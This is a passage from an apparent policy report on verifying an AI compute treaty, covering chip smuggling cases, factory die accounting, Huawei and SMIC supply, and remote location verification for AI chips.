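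Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, which is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia. However, such gaps can also arise because customs offices classify and value goods differently.

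Investigators who count only documented chips find far fewer. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At the price the universities and institutes paid, those shipments would have contained about 440 chips. The combined total of roughly 500 chips is enough for 31 groups of 16, and C4ADS warns that its counts almost certainly understate the true volume.

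### The prosecuted cases

The largest case concerns servers from an American manufacturer that press reports identify as Super Micro. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against a co-founder of the manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Prosecutors allege that the men used a company in Southeast Asia as the official buyer of $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these contained about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

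The manufacturer's compliance staff inspected the buyer's warehouse in August 2025. According to the indictment, the defendants had already replaced the real servers with thousands of non-working replicas. Before a separate inspection by the Commerce Department, two men used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto replicas. Security cameras filmed them, and prosecutors have the footage and details of the group's encrypted messages. The charges remain unproven.

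In December 2026 prosecutors extended the case to a Chinese businessman who allegedly financed the purchases. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports the allegation that he used his own companies to hide the real customers, including Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and buyers in China with ties to its military. Journalists had already found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 could be in storage or somewhere else outside China, so Epoch AI's researchers assumed that anywhere from none to all of them had reached China.

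Other cases are smaller. In one, a plea agreement indicates that 1,776 H100s bought through a company called Hao Global reached China. Another involves a company called Janford Realtor and 400 older A100s, equivalent to about 126 H100s. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that the owner of a California technology company was arrested. If those servers cost as much per chip as the ones in the Super Micro case, they contained nearly 10,000 chips.

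The authorities learned most of what they know about these schemes after the chips had left. BIS looks for smuggling in trade and licence data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and inspections abroad. Epoch AI points out that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender can reveal many earlier shipments. Late detection is still useful for an export control because it closes the route to future shipments. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher interviewed by Tavenner, describes the aim as disrupting large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling would be impossible.

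Smuggling could be detected too late for a treaty to prevent its effects. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of the Super Micro servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and they announced the first charges about ten months later. If those servers had the same mix of chips as the whole order, they had the computing power of about 29,000 H100s. A single covert project using them all could have performed about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in those ten months, about nine times the estimated training compute of GPT-5.

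More money for enforcement would probably help. When CNAS published its report, about $55 million of BIS's $191 million budget went to export enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers had made $140 million in profit from just three reported deals. But closer scrutiny of large transactions would miss the smallest ones. One order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, but a buyer who wanted 16 chips could avoid one.

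### How much leakage each limit allows

To fill one illegal cluster, smugglers would have to divert more than a fifth of the 2024–25 flow to a single owner if the limit were 100,000 chips, but only one chip in 28,000 if it were 16 chips. The table uses the rounded figure of 450,000 chips and, for comparison, 660,000 H100-equivalents.

| Size of cluster | Clusters that 450,000 chips would fill | Clusters that 660,000 H100-equivalents would fill | Share of the 450,000 chips that fills one |
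|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 45 | 66 | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 660 | 0.22% |
| 100 | 4,500 | 6,600 | 0.022% |
| 16 | 28,000 | 41,000 | 0.0036% |

An enforcement agency that stopped 99.8 percent of this smuggling would therefore still let through about 900 chips in two years, nearly enough for a cluster of 1,000. The cluster counts are upper bounds because smugglers sold to many separate buyers. Chinese dealers told *The New York Times* in 2024 that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one described an order for 2,000. Any one of these orders would seriously violate a limit of 16 chips, but a buyer would have to combine many of them to exceed a limit of 10,000.

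The rate of smuggling can also be compared with the steady supply of chips that a covert project needs to complete a run in 740 days. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved an average of about 900 H100-equivalents a day in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's figures for the world's stock and its growth imply that manufacturers added about 34,000 a day in the year to March 2026.

| Training total | H100-equivalents needed | Share of world supply | Cut in 2024–25 smuggling needed to prevent it |
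|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 53 a day | 0.16% | 94% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5.3 a day | 0.016% | 99.4% |
| 10^25 FLOP | one every 2 days | 0.0016% | 99.94% |
| 10^24 FLOP | one every 19 days | 0.00016% | 99.994% |

The last column assumes the worst case, in which a single project receives every chip that gets through. If a treaty also halted or capped chip production, smugglers would have fewer new chips to steal, so the tolerable share would rise.

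### What a treaty would change

Export controls can succeed even if tens of thousands of chips are smuggled into China, because their aim is to keep China's total computing power below America's. China has received only about a tenth of the world's AI compute since 2022, and the controls are probably part of the reason. A compute limit has to prevent even one cluster above the threshold, so the same amount of smuggling could defeat it.

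On the other hand, a treaty's inspectors would have help from the Chinese government that American officials lack. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them online and buyers can run them openly. If China joined a treaty, its government would have to outlaw this trade and prosecute the sellers. Buyers would also have to hide their chips, which could be found in searches for hidden clusters. Many of today's customers are companies and universities that want ordinary commercial or scientific computing, and most would probably not take that risk if they could rent monitored chips legally.

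Shared records would make diversion easier to notice. A chip may pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate that leaks probably came from the company's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). CNAS proposed that sellers notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of owner. Under a treaty, both governments could keep a register of these notices and compare it with their customs data, so a gap like the one in the Malaysian trade figures would prompt an inquiry within weeks instead of years.

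But the people who keep records can falsify them. In the Super Micro case, the defendants, one of whom was a director of the manufacturer, allegedly prepared false documents that named the front company as the final user. A register would have contained the same false name. Smugglers in a treaty country might not need to cross a border. An American project could divert chips on their way from a factory to a data centre inside the United States, without passing through customs.

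The comparison is least favourable if a party directs the smuggling itself. A government can order its customs officers to ignore a shipment, give a front company genuine papers and warn it before inspectors arrive. Grey-market prices in China, perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's, would not deter it either. At double the 2025 price, 20,000 H100s would cost $1.2 billion.

Some evidence links the existing trade to the Chinese state, but there is no proof that Beijing runs it. Oreskovic cites a *New York Times* report in which American intelligence sources said that several Megaspeed executives had direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. Prosecutors say that a company owned by the alleged financier develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar. C4ADS found that most of the universities and institutes in its procurement records have ties to the government and the defence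 industry. Ordinary commercial demand could still explain most of the trade, because Chinese developers had few good alternatives to Nvidia's chips.

A treaty would therefore probably eliminate much of the commercial smuggling, leaving state-backed smuggling, which is smaller but harder to detect. At a limit of 100,000 chips, even a government would have to divert enough chips to leave a gap in the accounts about twice the size of Megaspeed's. At 1,000 chips or fewer, the gap could be too small to distinguish from ordinary errors in the records, and a state that makes its own chips might not need to smuggle any. Inspectors could detect replicas by testing the servers instead of reading the labels. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends checking each chip's location remotely and following up suspicious results with physical inspections.

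## Chip factories and the control of new supply

A state with its own chip industry can acquire hidden chips without smuggling them, either by building a factory in secret or by keeping back part of the output of a factory that inspectors already know about. Either way, it needs few chips compared with what the industry produces. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or about 2,400 a day. The 53 a day that a covert project needs for 10^27 FLOP would be about 2 percent of Huawei's output and less than a thousandth of Nvidia's.

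### From lithography machine to server

A lithography machine uses light to print circuits on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 30 centimetres across. The factory cuts the wafer into dies, the pieces that do the calculations. A packaging plant joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the dies with data. Buyers call the finished package a chip. Assemblers then build the chips into servers.

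| Step | Main firms | What an inspector could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML makes all the most advanced ones | machines sold, and where each one stands |
| Fabrication | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips; SMIC is the main Chinese producer | wafers, working dies and faulty dies |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, about 99%; CXMT and XMC in China, about 1% | stacks sent to each packaging plant |
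| Packaging | TSMC for Nvidia; Chinese firms include JCET, Tongfu and Huatian | finished chips, by serial number |
| Server assembly | many, including Foxconn and Super Micro | chips in each server, and its destination |

TSMC's share comes from the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The memory shares follow from Epoch AI's model for 2026, in which Nvidia buys 52 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and gets 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese makers supply to Huawei.

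Counting at several steps lets inspectors compare the records of separate companies. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips contains two dies and eight memory stacks, so a packaging plant that hid 1,000 chips would have to explain 8,000 missing stacks. The memory makers in South Korea and the United States would have records of delivering them. In China the check is weaker, because one government could order every company in the chain to falsify its books.

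Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and think supply chain controls could probably prevent covert chip production for years. But a register of EUV machines would miss existing Chinese production, because SMIC has no EUV machines and makes Huawei's chips by exposing each wafer several times with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) equipment.

### Keeping accounts at the factory

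Fewer than 20 factories make the leading AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, who propose that states register them and accept inspections and continuous monitoring. At each factory, inspectors could keep an account of dies:

**dies missing = opening stock + dies on new wafers − dies shipped − faulty dies destroyed − closing stock**

The number of dies on a wafer follows from its design, so inspectors can calculate the second term exactly. The uncertainty lies in how many of those dies work. This share, the yield, falls steeply as dies get larger, because a single defect can ruin a die. If defects fall at random,

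**yield = e^(−D × A)**

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI assumes, as an illustration, that 70 percent of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor work. The same density of defects would give a yield of 35 percent for the 400-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, and 12 percent for dies of 800 square millimetres.

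TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a Chinese commentary that gives no source for most of its claims, puts SMIC's 2025 yield at just over 50 percent. If the true yield is 50 percent but SMIC reports 35 percent, Huawei could hide three of every ten chips from inspectors who count only wafers. At Huawei's expected 2026 output, that would be about 22,000 H100-equivalents a month.

Inspectors therefore have to see the faulty dies too. If they count every reject and watch it being destroyed, a factory that reports a good die as faulty and keeps it will be one reject short. Once a plant has packaged a chip, inspectors can record its serial number and seal it into a container. They can then check the number and the seal when the chip arrives at a declared data centre, where they would also test some of the chips in case the serial numbers were false.

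### What carries over from nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have kept similar accounts for decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews their methods and record. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, monitor it with cameras and seals, and check that each facility's layout matches its declared design. Most of these methods transfer easily to chip factories. For example, checking the layout would reveal an undeclared door or production line.

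Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects and a careful count can be exact. Plutonium often passes through a plant as a liquid or powder, so inspectors have to measure it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms a year and inspectors could measure it only to within 1 percent, 80 kilograms could go missing within the margin of error.

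Guarding a chip factory's exits is harder, because chips are so small. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors stayed at the gate of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile. The dies for 100 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips would fit in a teacup, so inspectors at a chip factory would have to search people as well as lorries, or rely on the count inside.

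Nuclear history also suggests that inspectors could miss undeclared chip factories. The original IAEA system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Governments responded with agreements, called Additional Protocols, that made it easier to inspect suspected sites. Baker knows of no major failure under the strengthened system, although a secret programme could have gone undetected.

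Baker notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting with a limited system that states can expand. For chips, states could start with a register of factory output.

### Huawei and SMIC

China's own supply chain is the hardest part of chip manufacturing to control, because the United States and its allies cannot shut it down from outside. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, close to the 812,000 that Tom's Hardware reports. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million, which *The Wall Street Journal* reports is also Huawei's target. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, conclude that Nvidia will still produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei.

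Much of Huawei's chip output has depended on foreign parts. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch AI calls a shell company. Sophgo has denied any business with Huawei. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million foreign memory stacks before American controls took effect. An Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, needs eight stacks, so less than 1 percent of the stockpile would have been enough for a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, but a treaty would still need declarations of memory and unpackaged dies as well as finished chips.

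With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make only about 240,000 chips in 2026, or 120,000 H100-equivalents. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. These low estimates matter for competition between China and the United States, but they offer inspectors little reassurance, because 120,000 H100-equivalents is six times what a run of 10^27 FLOP needs.

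The chips are also weaker. The best version of the Ascend 950 runs 8-bit calculations at half the speed of an H100. SMIC's most advanced process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. A teardown of a phone processor made with this SMIC process found the circuits denser than before but still much less efficient than foreign ones (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. A covert project could face the same trouble with fewer outside experts to help.

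Analysts disagree about what limits production. Epoch AI blames the shortage of HBM. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, emphasise SMIC's limited capacity, and James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that the company was using 93.7 percent of its capacity. TMTPost says that SMIC aims to process 70,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2026, enough for 2.6 million AI chips a year. Those figures are inconsistent, because that many wafers could hold about ten million dies of the Ascend 950's size, enough at a 50 percent yield for 2.5 million chips a month.

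If the wafer figure is right, most of the capacity must go to phone processors and other products. SMIC could then make 25,000 extra Ascend chips a month by switching 1 percent of its wafers to them, provided Huawei had enough memory. Inspectors would have to check every wafer on these production lines, whatever product it is labelled as.

### Comparing production with a data centre

Inspectors could also compare a factory's shipments with the chips in data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) tried to do this from outside the site. They identified four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips and concluded that three were in use, because coloured blurs on the cooling fans in satellite images suggested that the fans were turning.

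The researchers estimated that the buildings contained 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That interval is too wide for the estimate to confirm a declaration. The estimate also isn't an independent test of the production figures, because the researchers used sales data to infer which chips were in the buildings. They counted a 910C as 0.76 of an H100, while Rahman's specifications give about 0.6, so the parties would have to agree on a conversion before comparing their totals.

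Because Huawei's chips are inefficient, a hidden cluster of them would be easier to find from its electricity use and heat than a cluster of more efficient chips with the same computing power. By the figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's Horinger site uses 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.2 at Google's Omaha site.

Strong demand could also expose a large diversion. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, half the number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Customers like DeepSeek would notice the delay if tens of thousands of chips disappeared, but not if 100 did.

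### What each side would have to open

China would have to admit inspectors to SMIC's advanced production lines, the plants of the memory makers CXMT and XMC, the packaging plants and Huawei's server assembly lines. American inspectors could learn how SMIC makes fine circuits without EUV machines and which foreign tools it depends on. Washington could use that knowledge to tighten its export controls, so Beijing might demand relief from the controls before agreeing to inspections.

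The United States would have to open Micron's memory production, TSMC's Arizona factory and American server plants to inspectors. Nvidia would have to disclose enough about its designs for inspectors to confirm how fast each chip can run. But most of the production is in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which would not automatically be a party to a US-China agreement. TSMC would have to let Chinese inspectors, or an inspectorate that reports to China, into factories whose methods the export controls are meant to keep from China. South Korea and the Netherlands would also have to share records.

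Inspectors could protect some secrets by working only where wafers enter and finished dies leave. They would still learn the yield, which chipmakers guard closely. Under MIRI's draft treaty, that information would reach both American and Chinese intelligence services. TSMC and SMIC would probably find it easier to accept an agreement that kept factory data within the inspectorate.

### How a lower limit changes the count

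Huawei's expected output of 1.5 million chips in 2026 averages 125,000 a month, or 73,000 H100-equivalents. Each chip contains two dies, so Huawei would need 250,000 good dies a month, ignoring packaging losses. At a yield of 50 percent, SMIC would have to print 500,000. The table shows the yield the factory would have to report to hide enough chips for one illegal cluster.

| Hidden cluster, in H100-equivalents | Ascend chips needed | Share of a month's output | Reported yield, if hidden in one month | Reported yield, if spread over a year |
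|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 170,000 | 136% | impossible | 44.3% |
| 10,000 | 17,000 | 14% | 43.2% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 1,700 | 1.4% | 49.3% | 49.94% |
| 100 | 170 | 0.14% | 49.93% | 49.994% |
| 16 | 27 | 0.02% | 49.99% | 49.999% |

A cluster of 100,000 chips would take all of Huawei's production for six weeks, or 11 percent of it for a year. Inspectors with access to wafer and memory records should notice a diversion of that size. A factory that gradually diverted 10,000 chips could hide the loss by reporting a yield only half a percentage point too low, and yields can change by more than that as engineers improve a process.

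At 100, chance variation in yield can hide the diversion. If each of 500,000 dies independently has a 50 percent chance of working, the monthly number of good dies has a standard deviation of √(500,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 350, slightly more than the 340 dies the hidden cluster needs. Real yields vary more, because defects tend to occur in groups.

Under a lower limit, inspectors therefore have to count every die rather than estimate. The factory could try to hide missing dies by putting dummies among the rejects, like the replica servers in the Super Micro case. If there were 340 dummies among 250,000 rejects, inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one by examining about 2,200 rejects at random. If there were only 54, one for each die in a 16-chip cluster, they would have to examine about 13,500. A well-staffed inspectorate could do that if its inspectors could recognise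 a dummy. They would also need to check failed packages in a similar way, since Epoch AI assumes that one in five packages fails.

The same diversion is easier to hide in Nvidia's supply chain, which is much larger. Epoch AI expects it to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take only 5 percent of one month's output, and a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents would need about four chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that yearly additions to the world's computing capacity are growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a diversion of the same size will become a smaller share of production unless a treaty caps production.

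### Older factories, gaming cards and new designs

A state could avoid the monitored factories by using older technology. TSMC made Nvidia's V100, introduced in 2017, on a 12-nanometre process that is several generations behind the leading one. A V100 runs 16-bit calculations at about an eighth of the H100's speed, so matching 16 H100s would take about 127 of them. Four wafers would yield that many if half the dies worked. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 800,000 V100s, which would draw more than three times as much power as the H100s. Old factories are therefore poorly suited to supplying a large cluster but adequate for a small one, and inspectors enforcing a limit of 16 chips would have to monitor many more than 20 factories.

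Gaming processors pose a similar problem. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, and tracking each one would affect far more people than tracking AI chips. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card based on the same design as its top gaming card, has about the same speed on 4-bit numbers and the same memory bandwidth as Huawei's Ascend 950PR, and neither uses HBM. A treaty that spared gamers by using HBM to identify AI chips would therefore miss the 950PR, which Epoch AI expects to make up 750,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026.

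Huawei designed the 950PR for running models, and its slower memory makes it less suitable for many other tasks. A definition based on speed as well as memory would include it, along with the most powerful graphics cards. Scher and Thiergart suggest developing chips that can perform only certain AI tasks, such as running finished models. If manufacturers could make those restrictions hard to remove, inspectors could leave such chips out of the strictest accounts. Inspectors would have to examine the designs as well as the products to check that the chips had no hidden capabilities.

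### How long supply will stay concentrated

Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and thinks export controls will keep SMIC at the 5-to-7-nanometre level until then. Memory should improve sooner, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that CXMT's production of high-bandwidth memory will grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up to 20 times its expected output in 2026.

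Huawei also plans to stack dies, which would give it denser chips without better lithography. It expects to use the method in phones first and in an Ascend chip in 2030. China can still import most of the machines that bond the dies. If stacking succeeds, a register of lithography machines will become less useful, and inspectors will have to track bonding machines as well.

Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, cites industry observers who expect much greater breakthroughs within three years. The article appeared in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in that conclusion, but Epoch AI's slower timetable could also prove wrong. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that highly capable AI systems might find new ways to make chips, and AI has become much more capable since then.

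Chinese progress on AI chips would weaken export controls before it weakened factory inspections, which only require that there be few factories and that all of them be open to inspectors. Even if Huawei matched Nvidia, a few dozen large plants might still make nearly all the world's AI chips. A treaty with a limit of 10,000 chips or more could probably rely on monitoring those plants. A treaty with a limit of 100 or 16 chips would also have to cover older factories and graphics cards, and that production is already widespread.

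## Checking that declared chips have not moved

Even after inspectors have followed a chip from the factory to a declared data centre, its owner could move it to a hidden cluster, which is the simplest form of escape. Inspectors can guard against this by watching the building or by using location verification, which checks over the internet that each chip is roughly where its owner says it is. Researchers developed this idea mainly to catch smugglers, so most of the evidence about it concerns export controls.

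### How a reply time limits a chip's distance

The leading technique measures how quickly a chip answers a message. The verifier needs trusted servers at known places, which engineers call landmarks. Each check has three steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody can predict.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark confirms that the signature matches that chip and measures how long the reply took.

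The signal can't travel faster than light, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

**maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2**

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 1 millisecond after a landmark sends its query, the signal has travelled at most 200 km in total, so the chip is at most 100 km away. A chip in Shanghai could not appear to be in Singapore, about 3,800 km away, because its reply would reach a landmark in Singapore at least 38 milliseconds after the query. Radio travels through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 km for each millisecond of delay instead of 100.

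An owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. Satellite navigation is easier to deceive because a transmitter can send the receiver false signals. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore recommends the delay method over satellite navigation, even though the delay method is less precise.

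Ordinary network delays loosen the distance limit, because cables follow indirect routes, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra tenth of a millisecond adds 10 km to the limit. Landmarks can repeat the measurement and keep the shortest time, and using several landmarks can narrow the area where the chip must be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. Nvidia could add the function through a firmware update, a change to the chip's built-in software. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) notes that developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

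Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A circle with that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, more than Luxembourg. That is usually accurate enough to tell whether a chip has left the country, which is what matters for export controls. But under a treaty, an owner could move chips to a secret building 10 km away without being detected by the check. A landmark inside the data centre could set a much tighter limit, since a round trip of a hundredth of a millisecond means the chip is at most 1 km away. This would only work if the chip could reply that fast and the other party let someone install and protect the landmark.

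### What an extracted key would do

The signature proves only that something holding the secret key answered. If an owner extracted the key from a chip, an ordinary computer in the declared hall could sign every challenge with the right delay while the chip ran elsewhere. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each challenge to the distant chip and wait for the signature, and the longer delay would expose the move. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key to be the main security problem of remote location checks.

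In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests. Even if it wrongly rejected only one chip in 100,000, checking 20 million chips once would produce 200 false alarms.

A low cluster limit makes key extraction more attractive. If a laboratory needed one day to extract each key, it could extract the keys from 16 chips in about two weeks, but 100,000 chips would take 274 years. A software flaw that exposed many keys at once would remove this delay. A government might not need to extract keys from chips made at home, because the manufacturer could supply them. Huawei could give the Chinese government copies of the keys it installs, and Nvidia could do the same for the US government. Inspectors would therefore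 have to supervise key installation at the factory or record each chip's fingerprint there.

### How the methods compare

In its September 2026 study, CSET judged location methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Besides delay measurement, it considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, satellite navigation, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and delay measurement met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate.

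The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurement did, so the researchers would use inspectors mainly to follow up suspicious results. IAPS had estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, or about five cents per chip for 20 million chips. CSET describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial", and inspectors to follow up the alarms would be an additional expense.

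CSET expects location checks to help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, but it does not think anyone can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. It also warns that the debate has paid too little attention to the method's weaknesses. One is that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, an objection that *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) also raises. A chip can sit in its declared hall while a customer on another continent trains a model on it, so inspectors need separate checks on what a chip computes.

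IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that delay checks reveal little during shipping and storage, because chips that are switched off can't respond. An owner could claim that missing chips were in a warehouse, so a treaty would need a deadline by which every delivered chip must respond to a check or be seen by an inspector.

CSET suggests letting companies test any method that meets the four criteria before BIS decides what to require. A single organisation should know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and a certified third party should run the landmarks. For a treaty, both powers would have to trust that third party.

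### American legislation and Nvidia's software

In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring location checks. The Chip Security Act had passed a House committee in March, and on 8 December a senior House Republican released a defence bill that included it. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had already approved the chip measures, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026).

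The committee's March version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), offers several options, including delay measurement and periodic on-site audits. The department could also record each exported chip's location and user, but would not have to. Rehman, who has no legal training, calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after the law takes effect. If the final law keeps those deadlines, that could mean the end of 2030.

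The bill covers only exports, and most new computing power stays in the United States, so most of the world's AI chips would remain outside the system. A treaty would have to extend the checks to American data centres, something the US government has had little reason to do for export control.

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers confirm the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* says that the tool combines data from the servers with communication delays. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require the tool for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

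Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, less than 2 percent of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Voltgrid News reports that the announcement gave no starting date for the requirement, and that the signed reports work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes the H100. The tool might expose a dishonest reseller, but it offers much less protection against a government that can give orders to both the chipmaker and the customer.

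### Inspectors, cameras and seals

Inspectors could start watching declared data centres without waiting for new software or chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a simple system in which international inspectors count the chips and install security cameras to show whether any leave. The main requirement is political, because each party must let the other's representatives, or a shared inspectorate, into its data centres.

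Permanent teams at the 86 large sites on Epoch AI's September 2026 map could watch 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. The same approach becomes expensive at small sites, because a million chips in groups of 100 would occupy 10,000 rooms, each with its own cameras and doors.

Cameras are best at detecting the removal of large objects. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, and 12,500 such servers would have to leave a site to supply a cluster of 100,000 chips. Sixteen individual chips, however, would fit in a few bags. Inspectors could search everyone at the exit, as they might at a chip factory, but that would include repair staff who carry parts in and out every day.

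A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container or rack since the last inspection. Seals work better for chips in transport or storage than for chips in working data centres, where technicians open racks to make repairs. At Meta's reported rate of one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, a hall with 100,000 chips would have 48 failures a day. If technicians opened a rack for half of these failures, inspectors would have to replace 24 seals a day.

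To detect replicas like those in the Super Micro case, an inspector in the hall can choose a server at random and make it sign a challenge or run a demanding calculation. Rehman criticises the American bill for requiring only "periodic" audits, since an owner who knows the date can bring chips back or remove incriminating equipment beforehand.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes neighbouring systems that regularly confirm one another's presence. Removing one machine would break its links with the rest, though the checks don't reveal where the group is. Combining them with delay measurement would make it harder both to take a few chips from a hall and to move the whole group abroad.

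### Why better chips take years

Engineers can write new firmware in weeks or months, and can sometimes add a small component to a circuit board within months. Protecting a key inside the processor takes longer, because engineers must change the circuit design, test it and prepare new production masks. Nvidia's next chip generation, Feynman, is due in 2028 and is probably the first that could include a major change that designers have not already planned.

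By then, the world will have many more chips without the new protection. If the total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would rise from 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026 to about 137 million by March 2028. As a partial solution, Scher and Thiergart suggest a separate secure processor that manufacturers could attach to existing chips, in an enclosure that might destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Someone would still have to visit the data centres to install it.

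### How much loss a treaty can tolerate

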